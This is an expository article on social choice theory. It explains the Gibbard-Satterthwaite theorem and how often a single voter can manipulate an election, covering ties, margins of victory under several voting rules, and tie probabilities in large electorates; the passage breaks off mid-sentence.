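# How often a single voter can manipulate an election: ties, typical cases and the quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

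## What does the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem say, and what does it leave open?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It concerns elections in which voters rank the candidates and a fixed procedure picks one winner. Under almost any such procedure, some voter will in some circumstances do better by submitting a false ranking than an honest one. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected this in 1961, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently in his doctoral thesis that year and published it in 1975, according to a presentation on his work (Eichinger 2009).

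The theorem shows that such circumstances exist, but not how common they are. Their frequency may matter more to anyone choosing a voting system or deciding how to vote.

### Rules, profiles and manipulation

A voting rule, or social choice function, takes every voter's ranking of the alternatives and returns one winner. With m alternatives there are m! possible rankings without ties (6 for three alternatives, 24 for four). A profile is the complete list of rankings, one for each voter, so n voters can produce (m!)^n different profiles. The rule has to return a winner for every profile, including those where two alternatives tie, so it must include a way to break ties. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, writes that it makes no sense to study the manipulability of a system that allows ties without considering how to break them. Alphabetical order is the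 usual tie-breaker in examples.

Under plurality, the alternative that the most voters rank first wins. With m alternatives, the Borda rule gives each ballot's first choice m − 1 points, its second m − 2 and so on down to 0 for its last, and the highest total wins. Instant-runoff voting is the single transferable vote (STV) with one winner. Each round eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining alternative on that ballot, until only one alternative is left.

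Manipulation means reporting a false ranking to get a winner the voter truly prefers to the one an honest ranking would produce. Conitzer and Walsh use the word as a technical term, without implying wrongdoing, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. In their first example, three voters use plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking. One ranks a first, another ranks b first, and the third prefers c to b to a. If the third voter is honest, the three candidates tie and a wins. If the third voter ranks b first instead, b wins, which gives that voter their second choice rather than their last.

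A profile of the voters' true preferences is manipulable if at least one voter has a successful manipulation when all the others report their preferences honestly.

Under the Borda rule, a voter can tell a different kind of lie, as in an example from Meir's *Strategic Voting*. Two voters rank the alternatives b, a, c, d, and a third ranks them a, b, c, d but reports a, c, d, b.

| Alternative | Points from the first two voters | Third voter honest | Total | Third voter reports a, c, d, b | Total |
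|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 + 2 | 3 | **7** | 3 | **7** |
| b | 3 + 3 | 2 | **8** | 0 | **6** |
| c | 1 + 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| d | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With honest ballots, b wins by 8 points to 7, but if the third voter casts the false ballot, a wins by 7 to 6. The third voter already gives a the full 3 points, so the false ballot helps a only by moving b from second place to last. This takes at most 2 points from b, so the manipulation works only when the count is close. If two more voters rank b, a, c, d, then b leads by 14 to 11 with honest ballots and still wins by 12 to 11 when the third voter casts the same false ballot.

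Critics saw this weakness when Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the method in eighteenth-century France. He replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men," as Kelly (1993) recounts in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*.

Conitzer and Walsh give reasons why dishonest ballots might matter even if nobody objects to them morally. Well-informed voters gain influence over badly informed ones. Everyone spends effort working out how to vote. And a widely liked alternative may lose because its supporters desert it, expecting it to lose, without anyone finding out how popular it was.

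### The theorem and its exceptions

Gibbard's "precise statement" of 1977 covers any rule that uses ranked ballots, without any element of chance, to select a single alternative. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- it is manipulable, meaning that at least one profile is manipulable;
- it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their first choice from among the possible winners;
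- it has no more than two possible winners.

The last line counts only the alternatives that can win, not all the names on the ballot, so a rule with ten names and three possible winners is not exempt.

A dictatorship cannot be manipulated, because the dictator gets the best available outcome by voting honestly and nobody else's ballot has any effect. Majority voting between two alternatives cannot be manipulated either, because an honest ballot already gives a voter's favourite all the help it can, and a false one could only help the opponent. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, count a rule with only two possible winners as non-manipulable only if it is monotone, which means that moving a above b on a ballot can never change the winner from a to b. A rule that elected whichever of two alternatives had less support would not be monotone,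 and a voter could gain by ranking their favourite second. Meir's version of the theorem omits this condition and counts every rule with two possible winners as non-manipulable.

The theorem assumes that the voting rule does not use chance and that voters may hold any ranking of the alternatives. If officials instead put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and elect its first choice, no voter has any reason to lie. Chance does not help much beyond this, because Gibbard proved in 1977 that every rule that uses chance and is immune to manipulation is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or allow only two possible winners. Manipulation can also be avoided if voters' rankings are restricted. If the alternatives lie along a line, such as possible tax rates, and each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either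 direction, then electing the median voter's favourite is immune to manipulation. But as Conitzer and Walsh observe, nobody can make voters' preferences take this shape when they do not, and rejecting ballots that break the pattern would force some voters to misreport.

The proof relies on the fact that a rule immune to manipulation must be very rigid. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss 2023) sets out the core step. Suppose x wins, and voters then change their rankings one at a time, never moving x below an alternative they had ranked it above. Suppose one voter's change switches the winner from x to y. If that voter's new ranking has x above y, someone who sincerely held it would gain by submitting the old one. If the new ranking has y above x, the old one must have too, and someone who sincerely held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. The rule is manipulable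 in both cases, so under a non-manipulable rule x must keep winning. Gibbard's own proof, laid out in steps in *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek 2009), uses a non-manipulable rule to build a collective ranking. It compares x with y by moving both to the top of every ballot in their existing order, putting everything else below them in a fixed order, and seeing which wins. The resulting ranking respects unanimous preferences and compares each pair only by how voters rank that pair. Kenneth Arrow had already proved that with three or more alternatives, any collective ranking with these properties must follow a dictator. That voter is also a dictator over the voting rule.

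### One bad profile is enough

This argument shows that there is at least one profile at which some voter could gain, which is enough to make a rule manipulable, but it doesn't show how many such profiles there are. With three alternatives and 100 voters, there are 6^100 possible profiles, or roughly 6.5 × 10^77. The theorem makes no distinction between a rule that is manipulable at only one of them and a rule that is manipulable at all of them. As Vlek points out, manipulability does not mean that people can always manipulate, only that there is no guarantee they never can.

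Kelly counted manipulable profiles in elections small enough to examine in full. With two voters and three alternatives there are 36 profiles. For rules that the theorem covers, the number of manipulable profiles can be anything from 2 to 36. A rule that always elects the first voter's least preferred alternative reaches the maximum. The Borda rule with alphabetical tie-breaking has 14. With three voters it has 51 out of 216, a smaller share. Kelly also generated 50,000 two-voter rules by choosing the winner at each profile at random, and found an average of about 31 manipulable profiles out of 36. Only one of these rules did as well as Borda, but this is weak evidence in Borda's favor because random rules are also very poor in most other ways.

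For three voters and three alternatives, the least manipulable rule Kelly knew of has only 5 manipulable profiles out of 216. It elects one particular voter's favourite in almost every profile, so manipulation can be rare if the rule is close enough to a dictatorship. Quantitative versions of the theorem address the harder question of whether manipulation can be equally rare under a rule worth using.

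Meir (2016), in *Manipulation and Strategic Voting*, suggests that if only one or two of the (m!)^n possible profiles were open to manipulation, "maybe we can live with" the voting rule. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik made a similar point soon after Gibbard and Satterthwaite, writing that if the likelihood of strategic voting is negligible, "one need not be unduly worried" about the mere possibility (quoted in Xia 2023, *The Impact of a Coalition*).

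### What "how often" means

The probability that an election can be manipulated depends on how votes are distributed. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that no general result could show manipulation to be common under every distribution, because some distributions contain only profiles where the rule can't be manipulated. They use the standard model, impartial culture, in which each voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random from all m! rankings. Every profile is then equally likely, so probabilities can be found by counting profiles, as Kelly did.

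Impartial culture assumes that each voter's ranking is drawn independently, with every ranking equally likely. Xia notes that it has been widely criticized as unrealistic. Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) calculated the share of manipulable outcomes under impartial anonymous culture, which treats every possible tally of the rankings as equally likely. For three alternatives and up to 10,000 voters, they found a smaller share than under impartial culture.

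Two assumptions about the rule recur in results about frequency. A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, so that shuffling the ballots among the voters never changes the winner. It is neutral if it treats all alternatives alike, so that exchanging two alternatives' names on every ballot exchanges them in the result. These properties can conflict, as Mossel and Rácz show with a two-person election. One voter ranks a first, the other ranks b first, and the rule elects, say, a. If the voters trade ballots, a must win again by anonymity. But exchanging the names a and b on the original ballots produces the same new profile, so b must win by neutrality. With three alternatives, a rule can have both properties unless the number of voters is a multiple of three. Most familiar rules keep anonymity and give up neutrality when they break ties. When Kelly instead broke Borda ties by the first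 voter's ranking, which is neutral but not anonymous, the number of manipulable profiles rose from 14 to 18.

For large electorates, results are stated as rates of growth or decline instead of exact counts. A probability is O(1/√n) if, for large n, it is at most some constant times 1/√n. It is Ω(1/√n) if it is at least some positive constant times 1/√n, and Θ(1/√n) if both hold, so that it shrinks at that rate. The notation omits the constant. For example, 50/√n and 0.001/√n are both Θ(1/√n), but with a million voters the first is 5 per cent and the second is one in a million. The notation does distinguish slow decline from fast decline. At n = 100, the inverse polynomial 1/n^3 is one in a million, while the exponentially small 1/2^n is already below 10^−30.

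At least three quantities could measure how often manipulation is possible. The first is the share of manipulable profiles, known as the Nitzan-Kelly index. It counts each manipulable profile once, no matter how many voters could gain by manipulating.

The second is a single voter's manipulation power. Friedgut and colleagues define it as the chance that a given voter gains by submitting a random ranking instead of their true one, when the true ranking and the other votes are also random. Because the voter doesn't choose the ranking strategically, a profile at which only one false ballot in six would work contributes only a sixth of its weight.

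The third is the expected number of voters who can manipulate, which is the sum, over all voters, of the probability that each has a successful lie available. Meir calls this probability "manipulation power", but Friedgut and colleagues defined that term differently. Meir's version assumes that a voter finds a successful lie whenever one exists, rather than guessing at random. With three alternatives the two quantities can differ by a factor of at most six, but ten alternatives allow more than 3.6 million rankings, so a random guess may be much less likely to succeed than a calculated lie.

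In Kelly's two-voter Borda election, each voter can gain by misreporting at 7 of the 36 profiles. No profile is manipulable by both voters, so the share of manipulable profiles is 14/36, or 39 per cent, and the expected number of manipulators is 0.39. At each of these profiles, only one of the six possible ballots helps the voter. Each voter's manipulation power, the chance that a random ballot helps at a random profile, is therefore 7/216, or about 3 per cent.

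The measures can differ much more in a large electorate. Suppose 100 voters use plurality rule, with 40 voting for a, 40 for b and 20 for c, and ties going to a. If half of c's supporters prefer b to a, any one of those ten could elect b by switching, but this counts as only one manipulable profile. Now suppose, for illustration, that with a million voters and three alternatives, one profile in a thousand is this close, with a tenth of the electorate in the same position as those ten voters.

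| Measure | Two-voter Borda | Imagined plurality election, one million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manipulable profiles | 39% | 0.1% |
| One voter's manipulation power | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| Expected number of voters who can manipulate | 0.39 | 100 |

An election official would conclude from the first line of the last column that manipulation is rare. A given voter's chance of being able to gain by lying is even smaller, at one in ten thousand, and the chance that a random lie helps is a third of that. The expected number of voters who could gain is still 100, because in the rare close election 100,000 voters have the opportunity at once.

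## When can one ballot change the winner?

One ballot can change the winner only when an election is tied or nearly tied, and the exact condition depends on the voting rule and its tie-breaker. A single voter can sometimes overturn a one-vote lead under plurality and a lead of several points under Borda. Under instant-runoff voting, the tie that matters may come early in a count that ends with a large majority. Researchers often simplify the condition to a tie, which is nearly right. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) states that if an election is not tied, no voter acting alone can change the outcome, so nobody has a reason to cast a false ballot. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) likewise treats a plurality profile without a tie as one that nobody can manipulate.

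### Plurality

Suppose a wins under plurality when everyone votes honestly, and some voter would like to elect b instead. This voter must rank a third alternative, c, first, because a voter who ranks a first has nothing to gain and one who ranks b first already votes for b. Switching from c to b gives b one more vote and leaves a's total unchanged, so it cuts a's lead over b by one.

If ties between a and b go to a, the switch works only when the two are exactly level. When a leads by one vote, the switch produces a tie, which a wins. If ties go to b, then a needs a lead of at least one vote to win, and the switch works only when the lead is exactly one. Under either tie-breaker, b must also finish ahead of all the other alternatives.

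A supporter of a who switched to b would change the lead by twice as much, because a would lose a vote and b would gain one. Such a voter can change the winner across a wider range of leads, but only by making their own favourite lose.

| Ties between a and b go to | Leads at which a supporter of c can elect b | Leads at which a supporter of a can elect b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 or 2 |

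Without a tie-breaker, a supporter of c could turn a win for a into a tie, or a tie into a win for b, but could not turn a win for a into a win for b. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) therefore describe plurality as manipulable by a single voter if it has a deterministic tie-breaker, and by a coalition otherwise.

The margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that must change for the winner to change, measures closeness under every voting rule. One ballot can change the winner exactly when the margin of victory is 1. This margin can be smaller than the lead. If a leads b by 1,000 votes under plurality and ties go to a, the margin of victory is 501, since each ballot that moves from a to b cuts the lead by two. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to work out how decisive an election must be before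 officials can add random noise to protect voters' privacy and still announce the right winner.

### Borda

Under Borda, a single ballot can overcome a larger lead. Suppose again that a wins and a voter prefers b. The voter's honest ballot already gives b more points than a, by a difference d of at least 1. The difference is largest, at m − 1, when a ballot ranks b first and a last. Lying can therefore gain b at most m − 1 − d points on a, which is never more than m − 2. A voter who honestly ranks b immediately above a can gain b the full m − 2. A lead of exactly m − 2 points can then be overcome if ties go to b, but if they go to a, the lead must be at most m − 3.

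In the four-alternative example of the previous section, the limit was 2 points and the winner's lead was 1. With three alternatives the limit is 1 point, and Xia shows in *The Impact of a Coalition* that only two kinds of voter can take that point off a's lead over b. By reporting b, c, a, a voter with the ranking b, a, c moves a down to last place, and a voter with the ranking c, b, a moves b up to first. A voter whose true ranking is b, c, a already does all they can for b by reporting it.

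Even if a's lead over b is small enough to close, the manipulation can fail, because moving a to the bottom of the ballot raises the alternatives that were below it, and one of them may overtake b. With ten alternatives, a voter who prefers b to a can close a gap of at most 8 points. A voter who ranks a first and b last could, by acting against their own interests and swapping the two, shift the difference by 2(m − 1) points, which is 18 with ten alternatives.

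In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) also arrive at m − 2, but by asking how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would serve that voter at least as well as the best possible lie. Under Borda, m − 2 copies are always enough. Each copy gives b another d points over an alternative the voter likes less, so m − 2 copies give (m − 2)d points, which is at least the m − 1 − d points that a lie could gain. Under plurality, the worst case is about half the number of voters, and under instant-runoff voting it is n − 1. Extra honest ballots under these two rules go to the voter's favourite, who may be far from winning, while a false ballot can go to a contender. A lie that closes a gap of one vote may therefore be worth as much as thousands of honest ballots. Berker and colleagues also prove that no anonymous rule under which every alternative can win guarantees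 a figure below m − 2 for electorates of every size. Their figures describe only the worst case, so a rule with a low figure could still be manipulable often.

### Near-ties before the final count

Under instant-runoff voting, the final count can be a poor guide to how close an election was. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters rank A first, 30 rank B first and 30 rank C first. B's supporters all rank C second, and C's supporters all rank A second. B and C tie for last place, and the tie-breaker eliminates B. B's ballots pass to C, who beats A by 60 to 40.

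One of A's supporters could have prevented this by ranking B first. The first count would then have been 39 for A, 31 for B and 30 for C. C would have been eliminated, its ballots would have passed to A, and A would have won by 69 to 31. The voter helps their favourite win by moving it down their own ballot, even though A would otherwise lose by 20 votes.

| | First count (A, B, C) | Goes out | Final count |
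|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 40, 30, 30 | B | C beats A, 60 to 40 |
| One A supporter ranks B first | 39, 31, 30 | C | A beats B, 69 to 31 |

A different tie-breaker would not prevent manipulation. If it eliminated C instead of B, A would win with honest ballots, but one of B's supporters could get their second choice instead of their last by ranking C first. B would be eliminated with 29 votes to C's 31, and C would beat A by 60 to 40.

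A tie or near-tie for last place matters only if the winner depends on which candidate is eliminated. If 70 voters had ranked A first, 15 had ranked B first and 15 had ranked C first, A would have won whether B or C was eliminated.

In real elections, too, the last-round count can make the margin look larger than it was. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2011 contest for Balmain, a seat in the state parliament of New South Wales. The Greens beat the Liberals in the last round by 19,141 votes to 16,664, a gap that 1,239 changed ballots would have closed. In the round before, the Greens had only 14,584 votes to Labor's 13,809. If 388 ballots had moved from the Greens to Labor, the Greens would have been eliminated, so the margin of victory was at most 388. One voter could not have changed the result in either round.

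The ballots that can change the winner need not rank a leading candidate first. Blom and colleagues analyse an 86-ballot example in which the last-round margin is 17 but the true margin is 3. All three ballots put the first candidate to be eliminated at the top, and changing their second choice is enough to change the winner.

The margin of victory is hard to compute for instant-runoff voting because one change can alter the whole order of elimination. There are fast methods for plurality and Borda, but for instant-runoff voting the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every possible election. The difficulty comes from elections with many candidates, and it may not matter much in practice. The algorithm of Blom and colleagues took less than two seconds on each of 25 U.S. elections.

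### Condorcet methods

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote based on the voters' rankings. Condorcet methods elect this alternative whenever there is one. They differ in what they do when there is none, as when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

Suppose a is the Condorcet winner. If one voter moves a from above c to below it, a loses a vote to c and its lead over c falls by two. If a leads every head-to-head contest by at least three votes, it therefore remains the Condorcet winner whatever any single voter does. A near-tie requires a to lead some other candidate by only one or two votes.

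When a is the Condorcet winner, a voter who prefers b to a cannot make b beat or tie a by voting falsely, because their honest ballot already counts for b in that contest. A false ballot can only help them by ranking a third alternative, c, above a, so that a loses to or ties with c. Since a still beats b, b can win only if this leaves no Condorcet winner and the fallback procedure elects b. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that electing the Condorcet winner is immune to manipulation when voters' preferences are restricted so that there always is one.

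Copeland's method gives an alternative one point for each head-to-head contest it wins and half a point for each tie, and the highest total wins. Suppose that 101 voters use it, with ties in points going to b:

- 31 voters rank a, b, c;
- 20 voters rank b, a, c;
- 50 voters rank c, a, b.

With honest ballots, a wins the election, beating b by 81 to 20 and c by 51 to 50. One of the 20 voters who rank b first then changes their ballot from b, a, c to b, c, a, so c now beats a by 51 to 50. Since b also beats c by 51 to 50, each alternative has one win, and the tie-breaker elects b. The voter can get their favourite elected, even though b loses to a by 61 votes, because a led c by only one vote.

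Under Copeland's method, candidates can also tie without one ballot being able to change the winner. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by large majorities. The three then tie on points, and a fixed tie-breaker decides the winner. A single ballot cannot reverse any of the three contests, so it cannot change the result.

Another Condorcet method, maximin, scores each alternative by its worst head-to-head result and elects the one with the highest score. Hillebrand and colleagues note that one ballot changes each score by at most 2, and so the gap between the top two by at most 4. If the leader is more than 4 ahead, no single voter can change the winner.

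### Elections as points in space

All these conditions have the same geometry. The winner under an anonymous rule depends only on how many voters submitted each ranking. With three alternatives there are six possible rankings, so we can represent an election as a point with six coordinates, each the share of voters who submitted one of the rankings. With m alternatives the point has m! coordinates.

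Under Borda with three alternatives, a and b have equal scores when

x_abc + 2x_acb + x_cab − x_bac − 2x_bca − x_cba = 0,

where x_abc is the share of voters who rank a first, b second and c third, and so on. Each coefficient is the number of points by which that ballot favours a over b. The equation describes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line across a sheet of paper. On one side of it a has the higher score, and on the other side b does. Two more hyperplanes compare a with c and b with c. Together the three divide the space into regions, each with one winner, and the tie-breaker settles what happens on the hyperplanes themselves.

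When one voter changes their ballot, one share falls by 1/n and another rises by 1/n. The point therefore moves 2/n, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. This is 0.02 with 100 voters and 0.000002 with a million. The hyperplanes do not move as n grows, so one ballot can change the winner only in a layer around the boundaries that gets thinner. How often elections fall in this layer depends on how people vote.

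Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) prove this for groups of any size in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*. A group of k voters can change the winner only if the point lies within 2k/n of a boundary between regions with different winners. They also prove a partial converse, that with m alternatives some group of k voters can change the winner if the point lies within (2k − m!)/n of such a boundary. For a single voter and three alternatives, 2k − m! is 2 − 6 = −4, so the converse gives no information. Being close to a boundary is not always enough for one voter to change the winner, because a single ballot can move the point only in certain directions and by whole steps.

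This picture also applies to many voting rules besides Borda. Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, define a generalized scoring rule as one that turns each ballot into a list of numbers, adds up the lists, and chooses the winner based only on the order of the totals. The totals need not be the candidates' scores. For instant-runoff voting, the list can contain an entry for every candidate in every possible set of survivors, and each ballot adds one point to its highest-ranked survivor in each set. Comparing these totals shows who is eliminated in each round. For Condorcet methods, the entries can record who is ahead in each head-to-head contest.

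A boundary between winners can lie only where two totals are equal, and each such equality defines a hyperplane. Mossel and colleagues prove that the generalized scoring rules are exactly the rules that divide the space by a fixed, finite set of hyperplanes. With three alternatives, instant-runoff voting needs six hyperplanes, three for ties in first-place votes between two alternatives and three for ties between two finalists. Copeland's method needs three, one for each head-to-head contest, provided the tie-breaker picks the same winner throughout each region where alternatives are tied on points.

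Xia and Conitzer knew of no commonly studied rule outside the class, but Mossel and colleagues name Dodgson's rule as one. It elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. Copying every ballot the same number of times can change the outcome without changing any of the shares, so no division of the space into regions can represent the rule.

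### Pivotal voters with nothing to gain

A pivotal voter could change the winner by changing their ballot, but may not want to. Suppose 101 voters choose between candidates a and b by majority, and a wins 51 to 50. Each of a's 51 supporters is pivotal, because a would lose if any one of them switched. But none of them would gain by switching, and b's 50 supporters cannot change the result, so nobody can manipulate this election even though it is as close as possible.

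Slinko makes the same distinction for groups in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances to Influence an Election*. A profile is k-unstable if some group of at most k voters can change the result, and k-manipulable if such a group can manipulate successfully. The margin of victory concerns only k-instability.

With three candidates under plurality, some pivotal voters may be manipulators. Suppose a has 45 votes, b has 44 and c has 12, and ties go to b. All 45 of a's supporters and all 12 of c's are pivotal, since any of them could make b win by switching to b. But only c's supporters who prefer b to a can gain by doing so. If seven of the 12 have that preference, the election has 57 pivotal voters and seven potential manipulators. If all 12 prefer a to b, there are still 57 pivotal voters, but the profile is not manipulable.

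The tie-breaker matters here too. If ties went to a, one of c's supporters could create a tie by switching to b but could not make b win, so nobody could manipulate the election, whatever c's supporters preferred. Any of a's supporters could still make b win by switching to b, but this would not be manipulation because they prefer a.

The number of near-ties is therefore an upper limit on the number of manipulable profiles under these rules. The true number may be lower, depending on the preferences of the voters who can change the result.

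### A rule under which everyone is always pivotal

This upper limit is useful only if near-ties make up a small share of all profiles. This is true for rules that add up support and compare the totals, but not for voting rules in general.

In one voting rule, the three alternatives are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the six possible rankings of them are numbered 0 to 5. The rule adds up the numbers of all the ballots, divides the sum by 3, and elects the alternative whose number is the remainder. If the sum is 200, the remainder is 2 and alternative 2 wins. A voter who prefers alternative 0 can elect it by submitting a ranking numbered one higher or two lower than their honest one, and at least one of these always exists. Every voter can elect any of the three alternatives in this way, whatever the other voters do.

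The margin of victory is thus 1 at every profile, including those where all the voters agree. A profile is manipulable unless the winner is every voter's first choice, because any voter with a different favourite could elect that candidate instead. If all profiles are equally likely, the chance that n voters share a first choice is 1/3^(n−1). With ten voters this is one in 19,683, so more than 99.99 per cent of profiles are manipulable. Manipulable profiles become more common as the electorate grows, whereas under plurality and Borda a larger electorate makes each voter less likely to matter.

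Mossel and colleagues give a similar rule that uses only the voters' first choices. Both rules are anonymous, so treating voters alike does not by itself make a single ballot unimportant. Geometrically, every point has neighboring points with different winners, so no fixed set of hyperplanes separates the points into large regions with one winner each.

Nobody would choose such a rule for a real election. If three voters submit the same ranking, their numbers add up to a multiple of 3, so alternative 0 wins even if all three rank it last.

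## How often is a large election that close?

The chance of a near-tie depends on how people vote, and different assumptions about this give wildly different answers. Two candidates are enough to show why. Suppose n people each vote for a or b, and n is even, so that a tie means exactly n/2 votes each. (When n is odd, the closest result is a one-vote win, and the same reasoning applies.)

### Three models of a two-candidate tie

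In the simplest model every voter flips a fair coin, which is impartial culture with two alternatives. The votes can fall in 2^n equally likely ways, and C(n, n/2) of these, the number of ways to choose half the voters, give a tie. For large n,

P(tie) = C(n, n/2) / 2^n ≈ √(2/(πn)).

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula, n! ≈ √(2πn)(n/e)^n. With 10,000 voters the chance is 0.8 per cent. It is this high because a's total has a standard deviation of only √n/2, or 50 votes, so it nearly always lands between 4,850 and 5,150, and 5,000 is the most likely value. With a hundred times as many voters, the total spreads over only ten times as many likely values, so the chance of a tie falls in proportion to 1/√n, not 1/n.

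Now suppose that each voter independently chooses a with a known probability p, the electorate's lean. Every tied outcome then has probability p^(n/2)(1−p)^(n/2) instead of 1/2^n, so

P(tie) ≈ √(2/(πn)) × (4p(1−p))^(n/2).

At p = 0.51 the expression 4p(1−p) is 0.9996. Its 5,000th power is 0.135, so the chance of a tie among 10,000 voters drops to 0.1 per cent. At p = 0.55 the expression is 0.99, and the chance drops to about 10^−24. Owen and Grofman show in *To vote or not to vote* that the chance falls slowly while p is close to 1/2 and very fast further away. If p differs from 1/2 by q, the chance is multiplied by about e^(−2nq²) compared with an even split. A lean therefore has little effect only while q is small compared with 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 voters and a tenth of a point for a million.

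In the third model nobody knows the lean. Chance first draws p uniformly between 0 and 1, and each voter then chooses a with probability p. To find the chance of a tie, give each voter a random number between 0 and 1, and let those whose number is below p vote for a. Now p and the voters' numbers are n + 1 random numbers of the same kind, so p is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Every total for a from 0 to n is therefore equally likely, and

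P(tie) = 1/(n + 1),

or 0.01 per cent for 10,000 voters. Good and Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*, were among several groups who arrived at this model independently. It is the two-candidate case of impartial anonymous culture. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, state the result for one voter among N. The other N − 1 votes can give a any total from 0 to N − 1, so the voter's chance of being decisive is exactly 1/N.

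| How people vote | Chance of a tie, n = 10,000 | Chance of a tie, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Known lean of 51% | 0.1% | about 10^−90 |
| Known lean of 55% | about 10^−24 | below 10^−2000 |
| Lean drawn uniformly | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Making the electorate a hundred times larger divides the coin-flip probability by ten. Keeping the electorate at 10,000 but changing the known lean from 50 to 55 per cent divides it by more than 10^21.

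### Why uncertainty about the lean matters so much

One formula covers all these cases. Let f be the probability density of a's share of the vote, as someone would judge it before the election. A tie requires the share to hit one particular value out of values spaced 1/n apart, so

P(tie) ≈ f(1/2)/n.

If every voter flips a fair coin, the vote share is concentrated so tightly around one half that f(1/2) grows like √n, and the chance of a tie is of order 1/√n. If voters have a known lean of 55 per cent, the share is concentrated just as tightly around 55 per cent, and f(1/2) is practically zero. If the lean is uncertain, f(1/2) is a positive number that hardly changes with n, and the chance of a tie is of order 1/n.

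Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, argue for modelling the uncertainty before the election, because voters face that uncertainty when they decide what to do. Suppose a forecaster expects *a* to get 55 per cent of 10,000 votes, with a standard error of 5 points. A normal distribution with this mean and standard error has a density of about 4.8 at one half. Dividing that by the number of votes gives a chance of a tie of about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. The chance was 10^−24 when the lean was known to be exactly 55 per cent.

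Gelman and his co-authors find it hard to imagine forecasting a real election with a standard error below 2 percentage points. With an error of at least that size, the chance of a tie among n voters is at most about 20/n, even if the forecast is centred on 50 per cent. This limit is 0.2 per cent for 10,000 voters, a quarter of the chance if every voter flipped a coin, and 0.002 per cent for a million voters, a fortieth of the coin-flip chance.

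The chance of a tie also has a lower limit, which the philosopher Toby Ord derives in *Casting the Decisive Vote* by assuming that the distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Suppose a is the underdog and wins with probability u. If the peak of a's vote share lies below one half, the density never rises between one half and 1. The area under it there is u and the width is 1/2, so the density at one half must be at least 2u. (If the peak lies above one half, the same argument applied to b gives an even higher figure.) The chance of a tie is therefore at least about 2u/n. For example, if the underdog has a 1 in 10 chance of winning an election with 10,000 voters, the chance of a tie is at least about 1 in 50,000.

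The lower the underdog's chance of winning, the weaker the limit. The statistician Andrew Gelman welcomes the argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), but he adds in the discussion below it that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far less than one in the number of voters, because the state is so safe. He also criticizes "the p = 10^-90 crowd", people who put the chance of a decisive vote absurdly low. The table shows that a million voters are enough to produce such a number if someone treats a lean of 51 per cent as certain. Anyone who accepts such a figure must also accept that the underdog has practically no chance of winning. In the 10,000-voter example with a known lean of 55 per cent, the underdog wins with a probability below 10^−23.

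Voters may also resemble their families or neighbours without the whole electorate moving together. Le Breton and colleagues divide the voters into groups and draw each group's lean independently from a uniform distribution. If everyone belongs to a pair, the chance of a decisive vote is about 0.69/√N, compared with 0.80/√N for coin flips. It stays of order 1/√N as long as the groups have a maximum size. If the number of groups is fixed, so that each grows with the electorate, the chance is of order 1/N. Agreement within households therefore lowers the chance of a tie only slightly, but in a large electorate, swings across whole regions or the whole country make it much smaller.

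### Ties among three or more alternatives

With more alternatives, a tie can involve any number k of them. Under Borda, a three-way tie requires a's score to equal b's and b's to equal c's. a's score then also equals c's, so there are only two independent conditions. In general, a k-way tie requires k − 1 conditions. Under impartial culture, each condition multiplies the probability of a tie by about 1/√n, as the single condition did with coin flips.

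Xia proved that this rough reasoning gives the right rate. For any fixed number of alternatives, the probability of a k-way tie is Θ(n^(−(k−1)/2)) under every scoring rule with whole-number points, if n votes can produce such a tie. Two-way ties therefore have probability of order 1/√n, three-way ties 1/n, and four-way ties 1/n^1.5. The proof needs special tools because the usual central limit theorems have errors of order 1/√n, which is larger than the probability of a three-way tie.

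The proviso matters for some electorates because three alternatives can tie under plurality only if n is a multiple of three. Under STV, a k-way tie means that each of k alternatives could win, depending on how ties during the count are broken. The same rate holds, but with three alternatives a three-way tie is impossible when n is divisible by neither two nor three.

The rate also holds for maximin and for Schulze's method, a Condorcet method that compares alternatives through chains of head-to-head wins. Two other Condorcet methods are exceptions:

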